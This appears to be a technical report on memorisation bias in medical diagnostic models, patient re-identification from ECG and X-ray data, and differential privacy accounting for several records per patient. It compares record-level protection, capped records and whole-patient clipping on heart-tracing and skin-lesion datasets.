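In some later records the shift was above 70 percentage points. Some effects were still detectable more than 25 years after the training records. Only HEEDB, whose recordings go back to the early 1980s, covers intervals that long. Few patients in these datasets have such long histories, so the estimates for long intervals are based on relatively few records.

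*Memorisation Bias* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the effect in smaller experiments on chest X-rays and retinal scans. A small proportion of the patients who contributed data were affected. On the retinal scans, the number of affected patients rose substantially as the model grew from 1.5 million to 80 million parameters, even though the larger models were better at diagnosis.

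To measure the effect of these shifts on diagnosis, the team set a probability threshold for each condition, above which a model's prediction counted as positive. It then compared the two groups of models on patients who returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, each matched to a control of the same sex and similar age. Models trained on a patient's history had significantly lower sensitivity, so they missed more of the new conditions. For patients whose health had not changed, these models had significantly higher sensitivity and specificity.

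A model that learned from a patient's healthy years is more likely to call that patient healthy, whether or not this is still true. Its predictions therefore improve for patients whose health has not changed, which can make the results of a clinical trial misleading. Most returning patients have the same conditions as before, so researchers who do not analyse new conditions separately would probably conclude that the model works better for people in its training data.

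These comparisons used only later records with a significant change in prediction, so the size of the drop does not apply to returning patients in general. The number of missed diagnoses was modest. The harm is also simulated, because the team chose the thresholds after training and evaluated each model without a clinician who could question a wrong result.

### Recognising the person instead of the disease

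*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017) gives an example of how a model can get diagnoses right without learning anything about disease. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. No single cutoff speed separates the healthy from the ill. But a model trained on nine measurements from each person will classify the tenth correctly every time, because the only person who walks at 0.4, for example, is healthy. If that person later develops Parkinson's and still walks at 0.4, the model will still classify them as healthy.

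Medical records contain many markers that can identify individual patients. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) describes a classifier trained to tell people apart by their brain-wave recordings, without any diagnoses. Looking up each recognised person's diagnosis was enough to identify depression with an AUC of 1.0.

Chest X-rays also identify people. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two X-rays show the same person. It recognised 97% of same-person pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New abnormalities in the later image hardly lowered the rate, because the network relied mainly on anatomy such as the shape of the lungs and ribs. This is a problem for a diagnostic model, because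 a returning patient's X-ray still resembles the earlier one after the diagnosis has changed.

Heart tracings are somewhat less stable. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, used tracings from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital behind MIMIC-ECG. Their network correctly judged whether two tracings came from the same person 91.7% of the time, but a person's tracings grew less alike as the time between them increased. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, tested a network trained at a hospital service in Trieste on MIMIC tracings. Given one tracing, the network had to find another from the same person among those of about 14,500 patients. It succeeded 79% of the time when the two were a year apart and 64% when they were five years apart.

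Except in the walking example, these researchers trained networks specifically to recognise people. Their results show that the records contain identifying information, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. The evidence that diagnostic models use it is their lower sensitivity for new conditions, which is hard to explain unless they had attached old diagnoses to features of the person.

### The same models with privacy protection

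A hospital cannot easily avoid using a model on people whose records trained it, because developers normally remove names from training data. A list of those people would itself disclose who was in the data. The team adds that avoiding them is no remedy for a model trained on nearly the whole population, because there would be hardly anyone left to use it on.

The team tested differential privacy as an alternative on the two heart-tracing datasets. For each dataset, it used DP-Adam to train 200 models at each of four values of ε (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) with record-level protection, and the same number with patient-level protection. These 3,200 models accounted for most of about 8,200 hours of computation on data-centre GPUs. To make this feasible, the team reduced the network from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million. Smaller models tend to memorise less, so the counts below are not comparable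 with the results above.

For record-level protection, the team trained the models on all the earlier records. For patient-level protection, they kept only each patient's most recent earlier record and used the ordinary record-level calculation, which is valid because each patient then has only one record. This cut the training pool by about 70% on both datasets, from 475,512 records to 146,332 on MIMIC-ECG and from 6,147,511 to 1,767,104 on HEEDB. The team tested both sets of models on the same later records.

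| | Record-level, all earlier records | Patient-level, one record each |
|---|---|---|
| Later records, MIMIC-ECG | Significant changes even at ε = 1 | 0, 0, 0 and 2 records changed at ε = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| Later records, HEEDB | Significant changes even at ε = 1 | None at any ε |
| Training records, MIMIC-ECG | Significant changes even at ε = 1 | Up to 74,070 changed, at ε = 1,000 |
| Training records, HEEDB | Significant changes even at ε = 1 | None at any ε |

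Record-level protection reduced memorisation substantially, and more so at smaller ε. But at ε = 1, predictions still changed for a substantial share of both training records and later records. At the largest values of ε, some predictions for later records shifted by more than 40 percentage points on both datasets. With patient-level protection, the effect sizes on later records were about the same as those from randomly dividing the models.

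The changes at ε = 1 are consistent with the guarantee. Under the approximation used for the audit limits, one record can shift the result by about 0.25 standard deviations of the noise at ε = 1 and the δ used for MIMIC-ECG. For a patient with k training records, the average predicted probability of any diagnosis can therefore change by at most 2Φ(0.25k/2) − 1.

| Patient's training records | Largest possible shift at ε = 1 |
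|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points |
| 3 | 29 points |
| 5 | 47 points |
| 10 | 79 points |

A test that can detect a shift of three or four points may well find one, even for a patient with a single record. The limit for ten records is so loose that the record-level guarantee hardly restricts predictions for a frequent patient. This fits the excess attack scores at ε = 1 in the audit by Knolle and colleagues.

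### Discarded repeats or added noise

The team concluded that patient-level protection is much more effective than record-level protection against memorisation bias. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the patient-level models had a guarantee for the whole patient and also trained on less than a third of the records, with no repeats. Either difference could explain why the later predictions stopped changing.

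The results at ε = 1,000 help to separate the effect of noise from the effect of discarding repeat records. At this level the noise is very small, and a bound of e^1000 gives no practical protection. The patient-level models on MIMIC-ECG were plainly still memorising, since predictions changed for 74,070 training records. Yet predictions changed for only two later records, while record-level models at the largest values of ε moved some later predictions by more than 40 points. By a rough calculation, the two kinds of model need almost the same amount of noise at ε = 1,000. The main remaining difference is how many records each patient supplied, so most of the gap on later records seems to come from discarding the repeats rather than from stronger noise.

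The HEEDB results show the same pattern. When each patient contributed one tracing, training on it caused no detectable change in predictions at ε = 1,000, even for that same tracing. With about 3.5 tracings per patient, the record-level models' predictions still changed significantly at ε = 1.

A likely reason is that the model can memorise a single tracing through details that never recur, such as the electrode positions that day. Four tracings from one person share mainly the stable features of the heart, and their gradients align on those features. A later tracing has the same features, so the model applies the old diagnosis to it. The result is more convincing because the record chosen was the most recent earlier tracing, which should be the most similar to the later ones, yet it had almost no effect on them.

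Clipping is another possible explanation, because DP-Adam clips gradients at every ε, which limits the influence of unusual records even when there is hardly any noise. The team trained two non-private baselines that can test this, one on all the earlier records and one on a single record per patient, each with the same network and settings as the matching private models. The difference between the baselines shows the effect of discarding records alone, and the difference between a private model and its own baseline shows the effect of clipping and noise. The team plotted both baselines beside the private models, but in its written conclusions it credits patient-level protection as a whole and does not separate the two effects.

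At ε = 1 the two kinds of model also differ in noise. With the batch size of 1,024 and the 100 passes through the data listed for MIMIC-ECG, each patient-level model samples from a smaller pool, so each record appears in a batch about three times as often. The model therefore needs a noise multiplier roughly 1.7 times as large to reach ε = 1. This extra noise could account for some of the advantage at ε = 1, though the results at ε = 1,000 suggest that the patient-level models would have done almost as well without it.

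The near-zero counts come from keeping one record per patient, and may not hold for methods that keep several records and protect them together. Such methods would give the same formal guarantee at a given ε, but the model would still learn from a patient's similar records, and at a loose ε the old diagnosis might still carry over to new predictions. Keeping one record protects the patient only if the hospital has found all the duplicates filed under other identities.

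### The cost in accuracy

Diagnostic performance on unseen patients fell as ε fell, on both datasets and with both kinds of protection. Patient-level protection reduces performance partly because it discards about 329,000 tracings from MIMIC-ECG and 4.4 million from HEEDB, as does the one-record baseline. The rest of the reduction comes from clipping and noise, which do more harm when there are fewer records. At the settings above, a patient-level model on MIMIC-ECG trains for about 7,100 steps, compared with 23,200 for a record-level model, and each step is noisier.

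The team thinks its figures probably overstate the loss in performance, because it tuned the models only at ε = 100, as in the audit, and left out known engineering improvements for private training. It expects that patient-level methods that keep several records per person would recover some of that loss on large enough datasets.

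## Calculating the guarantee for several records of one patient

Keeping only one heart tracing per patient removed about 70% of the training data in the memorisation experiments. A hospital can keep more data by capping each patient at k records, training with ordinary DP-SGD, and calculating a guarantee for any k records together. The training program stays the same, but the guarantee the hospital can state depends on how it calculates ε. For a patient with three records in the run described below, published methods give ε values from about 10 to more than 150 for the same trained model.

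### Capping the records and training as usual

Chua and colleagues write the procedure out as an algorithm, which for a hospital goes like this:

1. Choose a cap k. For every patient with more than k records, keep k and discard the rest.
2. Pool the remaining records. From here on, the program ignores whose they are.
3. Give an accounting program the cap, the number of records, the batch size, the number of steps and the target ε and δ. It returns the noise multiplier σ.
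4. Run DP-SGD, clipping each record's gradient separately.

The guarantee for k records covers a patient's whole contribution only if the cap on records per patient applies across the whole training set. If two hospitals train a shared model and each keeps up to three records per patient, someone treated at both may have six. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong et al., 2023), a paper on training across institutions, lists this among the procedure's practical drawbacks.

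Step 3 works with any valid accounting method. Ganesh compares two of them on a run of 2,000 steps with a sampling rate of 1/100, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 0.000001. These settings match 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with 50,000 training examples, with about 500 examples in each batch. They would also suit a hospital with 50,000 records. For a single record, ε is about 3.

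### Where the general formula breaks down

The general group privacy formula multiplies the δ for one record by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of records, k. If a hospital wants δ = 10⁻⁶ for nine records and ε is 3 per record, the simpler version of the formula requires a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for each record.

But one record has an ε of 3 only at δ = 0.000001. At δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ its ε is considerably higher, which raises the exponential factor and requires a still smaller δ. That smaller δ raises the record's ε again, and in Ganesh's plots the resulting ε grows exponentially with k.

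Software can also lose such small values of δ to rounding. Ordinary computer arithmetic makes errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ when it handles probabilities near 1, which is much larger than a δ of 10⁻¹⁹. A tool in TensorFlow Privacy, a widely used library, applied the general formula to the run above and returned ε = ∞ for groups of nine or more records, although the patients' true ε was finite. Ganesh attributes this to numerical instability.

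The formula's main weakness is that it has to hold for the worst procedure with the same ε and δ, and better arithmetic would not remove this. It doesn't account for how rarely DP-SGD's sampling puts several of a patient's records in the same batch.

### One step as a mixture of bell curves

Ganesh's calculation considers a single training step and assumes the attacker knows every other patient's records and which of them are in the batch. The attacker can then subtract those records' gradients from the noisy sum and divide by the clipping norm C, which leaves noise of standard deviation σ plus whatever the patient in question contributed. This assumption does not understate the privacy loss, because an attacker who does not know which other records are in the batch can do no better than one who faces the most revealing batch.

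Each of the patient's k records enters the batch independently with probability q, so the number of them in the batch, j, follows a binomial distribution:

b_j = (k choose j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j).

Each clipped gradient has length at most 1 in these units, so j of them can shift the sum by at most j. The result therefore follows a Gaussian curve centred on 0 without the patient, and a blend of k + 1 Gaussian curves centred on 0, 1, …, k with weights b₀ to b_k when the patient is included. The attacker has to tell these two distributions apart.

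This is a mixture-of-Gaussians mechanism. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, developed this tool for training methods that add correlated noise across steps, where one record's effect on a step can take several sizes. They noted that it would also tighten group guarantees for DP-SGD.

For a patient with three records and a sampling rate of 1%, the weights are:

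| Patient's records in the batch | Probability in one step | Expected number of steps out of 2,000 | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | 1,940.6 | 0 |
| One | 2.94% | 58.8 | C |
| Two | 0.03% | 0.6 | 2C |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.002 | 3C |

All three records fall in the same batch in about one training run out of 500. The noise does not hide a shift of 3C well, but that shift is so rare that it adds little to the total.

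### From one step to 2,000

For any result x of a step, the attacker can compute how much more likely it is with the patient than without:

ratio(x) = Σ b_j · exp((2jx − j²) / (2σ²)), summed over j from 0 to k.

| Result of the step, x | Ratio for one record | Ratio for three records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 1.006 | 1.019 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 4.54 |

Most steps give results near zero, from which the attacker learns almost nothing. A result of 5 is strong evidence that the patient's records are in the training data, and without the patient, results that high occur in about three of every ten million steps.

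The natural logarithm of the ratio is the privacy loss of the step. The accounting program takes these steps:

1. It works out the probability of every possible loss in one step. This gives the privacy loss distribution.
2. It combines this distribution with itself 2,000 times. Losses add up across steps because each step has fresh noise.
3. For a candidate ε, it computes δ as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)), where L is the total loss. Only runs whose total loss exceeds ε contribute.
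4. It finds the smallest ε for which δ is at most 0.000001.
5. It repeats the calculation with the two distributions swapped, since adding a patient and removing one can give different answers, and reports the larger ε.

Ganesh's theorem states that, for DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ, T steps and independent sampling at rate q, no test can distinguish between datasets that differ by up to k added records better than the best test can distinguish between T draws from the single curve and T draws from the mixture. The same holds for removed records.

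The program calculates ε directly at the target δ, so it never needs 10⁻¹⁹. For the run above, it returned a finite ε for nine records, where the older tool returned infinity. Ganesh also plots a lower bound on the true value, k times the ε of one record, which is about 27 for nine records. Ganesh describes the calculated value as close to this bound and reports that it grows nearly linearly with k, even where ε is around 50. The program's advantage over the general formula grows as k rises and as the noise falls.

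The result is also tight. Ganesh gives an example that reaches it exactly, using a model with one weight in which k records always have a gradient of −1 and every other record has a gradient of 0. Therefore, no general analysis can improve on the result for an attacker who sees the model after every step.

Hospitals normally release only the final model. The guarantee still holds then, but it may overstate the risk. Ganesh conjectures that for neural networks in general the overstatement is small and may be zero, because earlier proofs that hiding the intermediate models strengthens the guarantee needed extra assumptions, such as a convex loss function (one with a single valley).

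### Why similar records do not raise ε

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all of the patient's gradients have the maximum length C and point in the same direction. The hospital therefore does not have to estimate how correlated the patient's records are.

A patient with ten unrelated records gets the same ε as a patient with ten copies of one record, even though the first patient is less exposed in practice. A hospital cannot claim a lower ε for the first patient, because the gradient directions depend on private data and change as the model learns.

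### Fixed batches and shuffled records

The binomial weights apply only if the program samples each record independently, which makes batch sizes vary. Ganesh has a second theorem for batches of exactly B records drawn at random from the whole dataset. When one of the patient's records enters such a batch, it replaces another record. The sum can then lose a gradient of length C and gain one in the opposite direction, a change of 2C. The number of the patient's records in the batch follows a hypergeometric distribution, the binomial's counterpart for drawing without replacement. The two distributions are almost the same when the dataset is much larger than the batch. A hospital that uses fixed batches therefore needs about twice the noise for the same ε.

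Many training programs use neither kind of sampling. They shuffle all the records at the start of each pass and work through them in order, so every record appears exactly once per pass, and neither theorem covers this. One safe method is to assume that the attacker knows the order. In the example, one record then shifts one step in each of the 20 passes by C, which is equivalent to a single release shifted by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations of the noise. This gives an ε of about 31 for one record, compared with 3 for independent sampling. The true ε for shuffled training may be far below 31 because the order is secret, but a hospital that shuffles its records cannot report the value of 3 calculated for independent sampling.

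Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, leave shuffling to future work and offer only a preliminary result for two steps. They do extend the mixture analysis to other kinds of noise, sampling with replacement, and groups in which some members join the dataset while others leave. Ganesh's simpler case, in which the whole group is present or absent together, already fits a single patient.

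In their experiments, the joint analysis allows more than 1,000 training steps and the general conversion fewer than 100, with a noise multiplier of 5, a sampling rate of 0.1% and a target of ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001 for groups of 16 records. The two methods give almost the same guarantee for a single step at those settings, but the small difference builds up with each step.

### Growth with the square root of the group size

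van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*, report a more attractive rule for shuffled training, in which the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of records. Their method clips differently from DP-SGD. It combines the gradients of a whole batch and clips the combination once, so the number of the patient's records in the batch does not affect how far that batch's result can move. In E passes, g records touch at most gE batches. Each batch has its own noise, and independent losses of this kind add up in squares, which gives a total shift of √(gE)/σ standard deviations.

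When the noise is large, ordinary DP-SGD with independent sampling has a shift of about kq√T/σ, where T is the number of steps. In the worked example, with 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling rate, this is 0.45k/σ, compared with 4.5√k/σ under the square-root rule. The linear formula gives the smaller value until k reaches 1/q, which here is 100 records from one patient.

Van Dijk and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in a disclaimer at the front of their paper. They assumed a stronger attacker than other analyses do and lost most of the protection that comes from random sampling. They write that their guarantees are significantly weaker and do not improve on existing work. A hospital should not use the square root of k to estimate the ε of ordinary DP-SGD.

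### Conversion through Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy

Before the mixture analysis, the main alternative to the general formula was Rényi differential privacy. It measures the average of the probability ratio raised to a power α, called the order. Privacy software adopted it widely because its privacy losses add up over training steps. The standard conversion for groups halves the order and triples the privacy loss each time the group size doubles, so the loss for k records grows roughly as k^1.58. The conversion works only for group sizes that are powers of two, so three records count as four.

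Kato and colleagues calculated what this does over a long run, with a noise multiplier of 5, a sampling rate of 1%, 100,000 steps and δ = 0.00001:

| Records from one person | ε by Rényi conversion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 32 | 2,100 |
| 64 | 11,400 |

They conclude that training should protect the whole person directly instead of converting a record-level guarantee. The table makes group privacy look worse than it is, because much of the growth in ε comes from the conversion. A Gaussian approximation of the same run gives an ε of about 300 for 32 records. That is still no useful protection, so the hospital would need more noise or a lower cap with either method. It is also about 100 times the ε for one record, so the nearly linear growth does not last once ε is in the hundreds.

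Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, replace the doubling rule with a formula that takes sampling into account. For a group of k records, the Rényi cost of one step at order α is at most

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ b_j · exp(α(α − 1)j² / (2σ²)),

with the same binomial weights b_j as before. It works for any group size and needs no numerical integration. They prove that it lowers the cost by a factor of about k^0.58 compared with the doubling rule, provided that the noise grows in proportion to k and that kq is greater than 1.

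In numerical comparisons for groups of 16 to 256 records, the new formula often needed less than a tenth as much noise as the doubling rule. In image classifiers trained with DP-SGD at ε = 4, the two gave similar accuracy for groups of up to 16 records. From 32 records on, the new formula gave clearly better accuracy, while the doubling rule required so much noise that one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10%, close to random guessing.

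These results concern groups with more records than most patients would have. The condition kq > 1 means the group has more than one record in an average batch, which requires more than 100 records at a 1% sampling rate. For small k the formula is very loose. With one record, σ = 1 and order 2, the exact Rényi divergence of a step is ln(1 + q²(e − 1)), or 0.00017, while the formula gives ln(1 + q(e − 1)), or 0.017, about 100 times as much. Jiang and colleagues prove that their upper bound matches a lower bound up to an additive constant, but in DP-SGD that constant recurs at every step.

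Rough calculations for three records in Ganesh's example show how far the methods diverge:

| Method | ε for three records |
|---|---|
| Floor: three times the ε of one record | about 9 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 9 to 11 |
| General formula (exact series) | about 14 |
| Rényi conversion by doubling, rounded up to four records | about 28 |
| Formula of Jiang and colleagues, whole-number orders from 2 | about 156 |

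The upper end of the mixture row comes from applying Rényi accounting to the mixture itself. This method works for three records at this noise level but fails for ten. Rényi accounting uses an average, which for ten records is dominated by the case where all ten fall in one batch, even though this has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ per step. Accounting with the full privacy loss distribution avoids the problem because the probability of such a rare event can be included in δ.

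Gaussian differential privacy, the approximation behind the audit limits, allows a quick estimate by hand because k records shift the result k times as far as one. In Ganesh's example, the shift μ for one record is roughly q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), or 0.59, so three records have a shift of 1.76 and an ε of about 9.4. The rule is exact for Gaussian noise without sampling. With sampling it is approximate, and here it slightly underestimates ε because it ignores the steps that sample two or three of the records together. The estimate is suitable for planning but not for a published guarantee.

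Keeping the whole curve of an attacker's error rates, instead of one number, does not fully solve the problem either. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* explains why. For some procedures, different points on the curve come from different worst-case pairs of datasets. A conversion that uses only the curve has to combine them all, so its result may be worse than any real pair of datasets could produce.

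### When a higher cap costs little

With the mixture calculation, ε depends mostly on kq, the average number of the patient's records in a batch. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that raising the cap therefore hardly changes ε if the batch size and the number of steps stay the same.

Suppose 50,000 patients each contribute one record and the average batch has 500, so the sampling rate is 1%. If each patient contributes three records, the dataset grows to 150,000 and the sampling rate falls to a third of 1%. Each patient still has an average of 0.01 records in a batch, and two or more of a patient's records appear in the same batch in only about one step in 30,000. The general formula's guarantee benefits much less from the lower sampling rate, because the formula has to allow for the worst possible combined effect of the three records.

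The benefit depends on how many patients have several records. If only a few hundred of the 50,000 have three records, the higher cap barely enlarges the dataset, q stays close to 1%, and ε rises from 3 to about 10. Which cap gives the best model depends on the data.

The same calculation works for any number of records up to the cap. A hospital that caps each patient at three records can choose its noise for three and also publish the stronger guarantees for patients with one or two.

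### Software

Google's open-source library dp_accounting has supported the calculation since at least March 2024. The user describes one training step as a mixture-of-Gaussians event by specifying the noise level, the possible shifts from 0 to k and their binomial probabilities. The library's privacy loss distribution accountant then combines the steps and returns ε. Schuchardt and colleagues used the same library for their experiments.

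*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of accounting to language models, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as the improvement on group privacy for DP-SGD. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) treats the worst-case pair of distributions for groups of records as well known and easy to compute with open-source software. A hospital that follows the cap-then-train procedure has little reason to use the general formula, as long as its training program samples records the way the accounting assumes.

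## One record, a few records or all of them: heart tracings and skin images

A privacy calculation gives the noise needed for a given cap on records per patient, but only training shows how good the model is. *Patient Privacy in Differentially Private Diagnostic Models* (Järv, Pahikkala and Airola, 2026) compares three ways of protecting patients on two medical datasets: keeping one record per patient, capping each patient at a few records and setting the noise with the mixture calculation, and keeping every record with whole-patient clipping. Every run gave each patient a guarantee of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁷.

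### Two datasets with very different patients

Few patients in PTB-XL, one of the datasets from the membership audit, have more than one tracing. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes the slightly larger first release, in which 16,758 of 18,885 patients had one tracing, 523 had three or more, and nobody had more than ten.

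ISIC 2020 has 33,126 close-up images of skin lesions from 2,056 patients. Dermatologists often judge a mole by comparing it with others on the same person, and Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021), in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, built the dataset so that models could do the same. They collected images mostly from clinics that see people at high risk and left out patients with fewer than three suitable images. They used one image per lesion, so each patient's images show different lesions on the same skin.

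| | PTB-XL | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 21,799 | 33,126 |
| Patients | 18,869 | 2,056 |
| Average records per patient | 1.2 | 16 |
| Median records per patient | 1 | 12 |
| Patients with a single record | about 89% | none |
| Share of training records left at one per patient | 86% | 6% |

### Whole-patient clipping step by step

Whole-patient clipping changes two things in DP-SGD. The program samples patients instead of records, and it clips once per patient. One step goes like this:

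1. Sample. The program picks each patient independently with probability q.
2. Sum within the patient. For each picked patient, it computes the gradients of all the patient's records and adds them up.
3. Clip. If a patient's sum is longer than C, the program shrinks it to length C.
4. Add noise. It adds up the clipped sums of all the picked patients, then adds noise and moves the weights as in DP-SGD.

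The guarantee does not depend on how many records a patient has, and the proof takes two lines. Let S be the total over all the other picked patients, and let g be the clipped sum of the patient in question. Adding that patient changes the total by

‖(S + g) − S‖ = ‖g‖,

‖g‖ ≤ C, because the program has clipped g.

Neither line depends on the number of records. Under DP-SGD, one patient's ten admissions could change the total by 10C, but here they change it by at most C, the same as one record in DP-SGD. The usual calculation for single records therefore applies, with q as the probability of drawing the patient.

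The proof requires that a patient's records affect only that patient's sum. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, breaks this condition because it rescales each image using the statistics of the whole batch. For the skin images, Järv and colleagues chose NFNet, a network that works without batch normalisation.

Clipping loses some information, and it loses more for patients with many similar records. Suppose C is 10 and a patient has 16 images, each with a gradient of length 2. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, their sum has length 8 and the program leaves it unchanged. If they are identical, the sum has length 32 and the program scales it down to 10. Charles and colleagues use a variant that averages a person's gradients before clipping, so that someone with 16 similar records has about the same influence as someone with one.

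The idea comes from federated learning, where each phone holds one person's data, so limiting the phone's update also limits that person's influence. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, trained language models this way and lost negligible accuracy when there were enough users. Most patients have too few records to train a useful model from their data alone, so a hospital has to mix everyone's records in one training run and keep track of which patient each record belongs to.

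### Heart tracings: a cap of three was worst

The heart models had to recognise six findings, including atrial fibrillation and blocks in the heart's electrical conduction. Järv and colleagues trained each version 15 times with different random seeds and reported the median AUC, averaged over the six findings. The intervals below show the variation between runs.

| Method on PTB-XL | Noise multiplier | Training tracings | AUC | Confidence interval |
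|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tracing per patient | 1.77 | 15,023 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Cap of three | 4.37 | 17,153 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| Whole-patient clipping | 1.67 | 17,418 | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.90 |

The same network trained without privacy reached an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a tracing with the condition above one without it, so the best private model ranked such pairs wrongly about five times as often as the non-private one.

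Raising the cap from one to three added 2,130 tracings, or 14%, and required about 2.5 times the noise. The noise has to hide three tracings from one person, although only about 3% of patients have that many. By a rough Gaussian estimate, the same noise gives a patient with one tracing an ε of about 3. Nearly nine in ten patients therefore got much stronger protection than the target, but the added noise made the model less accurate.

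Järv and colleagues blame the group privacy calculation, which they describe as imprecise by design, but the mixture calculation is tight for a patient who has three records. A better formula would not remove the drawback of protecting the majority as if they also had three.

Keeping one tracing per patient worked about as well as whole-patient clipping because there was little to discard, but it can still skew the data. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* describes randomly cutting each person's data to one record as the usual practice and warns that this introduces truncation bias. In a heart dataset, all the discarded tracings come from people who had several, and those people may well be sicker than the rest.

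### Skin images: one image per patient was worst

For the skin images, Järv and colleagues started from an NFNet trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its last layers to detect melanoma. They tested it on 600 images from an earlier ISIC collection, 117 of them melanomas.

| Method on ISIC 2020 | Noise multiplier | Training images | AUC | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image per patient | 2.53 | 2,056 | 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
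| Cap of three | 4.10 | 6,167 | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Cap of seven | 5.57 | 12,314 | 0.65 | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Whole-patient clipping | 0.92 | 33,126 | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.72 |

Only 584 of the 33,126 training images show melanomas. If a random sample has the same share, a training set with one image per patient contains only about 36 of them. A cap of three images per patient gives about 109, and a cap of seven about 217. A model cannot learn much about melanoma from 36 examples under this much noise.

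Almost every patient has at least three images, so a cap of three wastes hardly any noise on people with fewer, but it discards 81% of the images. Raising the cap from three to seven doubled the data and increased the noise by 36%, but did not improve the AUC.

Järv and colleagues conclude that protecting whole patients is justified whenever discarding the extra records would noticeably shrink the training set. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that sampling whole people also performed best in most of their tests on text.

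### Why the noise multipliers are misleading

On the skin images, the noise multiplier was 0.92 for whole-patient clipping and 4.10 for the cap of three. These multipliers apply to different kinds of training step, so they don't show that whole-patient clipping needed less than a quarter of the noise.

Järv and colleagues set the sampling rate to 1,024 divided by the number of training records, so that every method processed about 1,024 records per step. With one image per patient, a step draws about half of the 2,056 patients. With whole-patient clipping, about 64 patients supply the 1,024 images, and the program adds up only 64 clipped vectors. Training lasted about 30 passes through the data in each case, which gives these rough figures:

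| Method on ISIC 2020 | Sampling rate | Steps | Clipped vectors per step | Noise as a share of the largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image per patient | 50% | 60 | 1,024 | 0.25% |
| Cap of three | 17% | 180 | 1,024 | 0.40% |
| Cap of seven | 8% | 360 | 1,024 | 0.54% |
| Whole-patient clipping | 3% | 970 | 64 | 1.4% |

By the measure in the last column, whole-patient clipping has the most noise. Its multiplier is low because each step samples only about 3% of patients. A patient takes part in about 30 steps whether the model trains on one of their images or all of them, but 30 steps out of 970 are much easier to hide than 30 out of 60. A run with one image per patient, the same sampling rate and 970 steps would also need a multiplier of 0.92, but each of its 64 vectors would come from a single image, compared with an average of 16 images in whole-patient clipping.

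McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that the noise multiplier typically governs privacy, but the noise in the average gradient is a better guide to how well the model will learn. Anyone comparing record clipping with whole-patient clipping also has to consider how much of the signal remains after clipping.

Charles and colleagues give a rule for this that assumes C is just large enough to leave every gradient intact. The noise in a step is then the noise multiplier times the length of the longest vector added, which is the longest single-record gradient under record clipping and the longest patient sum under whole-patient clipping. With the multipliers above, whole-patient clipping adds less noise than the cap of three if the longest patient sum is less than about 4.5 times the longest single gradient. Sixteen gradients of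 equal length have a sum 4 times as long as each one if they are at right angles to one another, and 16 times as long if they are identical.

Whole-patient clipping therefore benefits when a patient's records differ from one another. The capped method does not, because its calculation always assumes that a patient's gradients point the same way. The skin dataset is probably a favourable case for whole-patient clipping because nearly every image shows a different mole. Ten scans of the same organ would be harder.

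Järv and colleagues used the same C for every method, so the noise on the skin images was about 4.5 times smaller than with the cap of three. In exchange, they lost the part of each long patient sum that clipping removed. They judge the trade-off favourable but do not report how often the program clipped a patient's sum, or by how much.

### Training time

On an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU, Järv and colleagues recorded these times for one model:

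| Dataset | One record per patient | Whole-patient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, about 100 passes | 27 to 30 minutes | 70 to 80 minutes |
| ISIC 2020, about 30 passes | 10 minutes | 4 hours |

Most of the time difference on the skin images is because each pass processes 16 times as many images. The PTB-XL training sets are nearly the same size, so their times are a better measure of the method itself. Järv and colleagues estimate that their program is about three times slower than record-level training in Opacus, a widely used library for private training in PyTorch.

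McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, found that Opacus itself was roughly 6 to 10 times slower than ordinary PyTorch at training convolutional networks, the type that the heart models use. They tested it on dummy data with a consumer graphics card. If the heart network slowed down by a similar amount, whole-patient clipping took perhaps 15 to 30 times as long as training without privacy. This hardly matters for a model that trains in minutes, but it would matter to a hospital training a large one.

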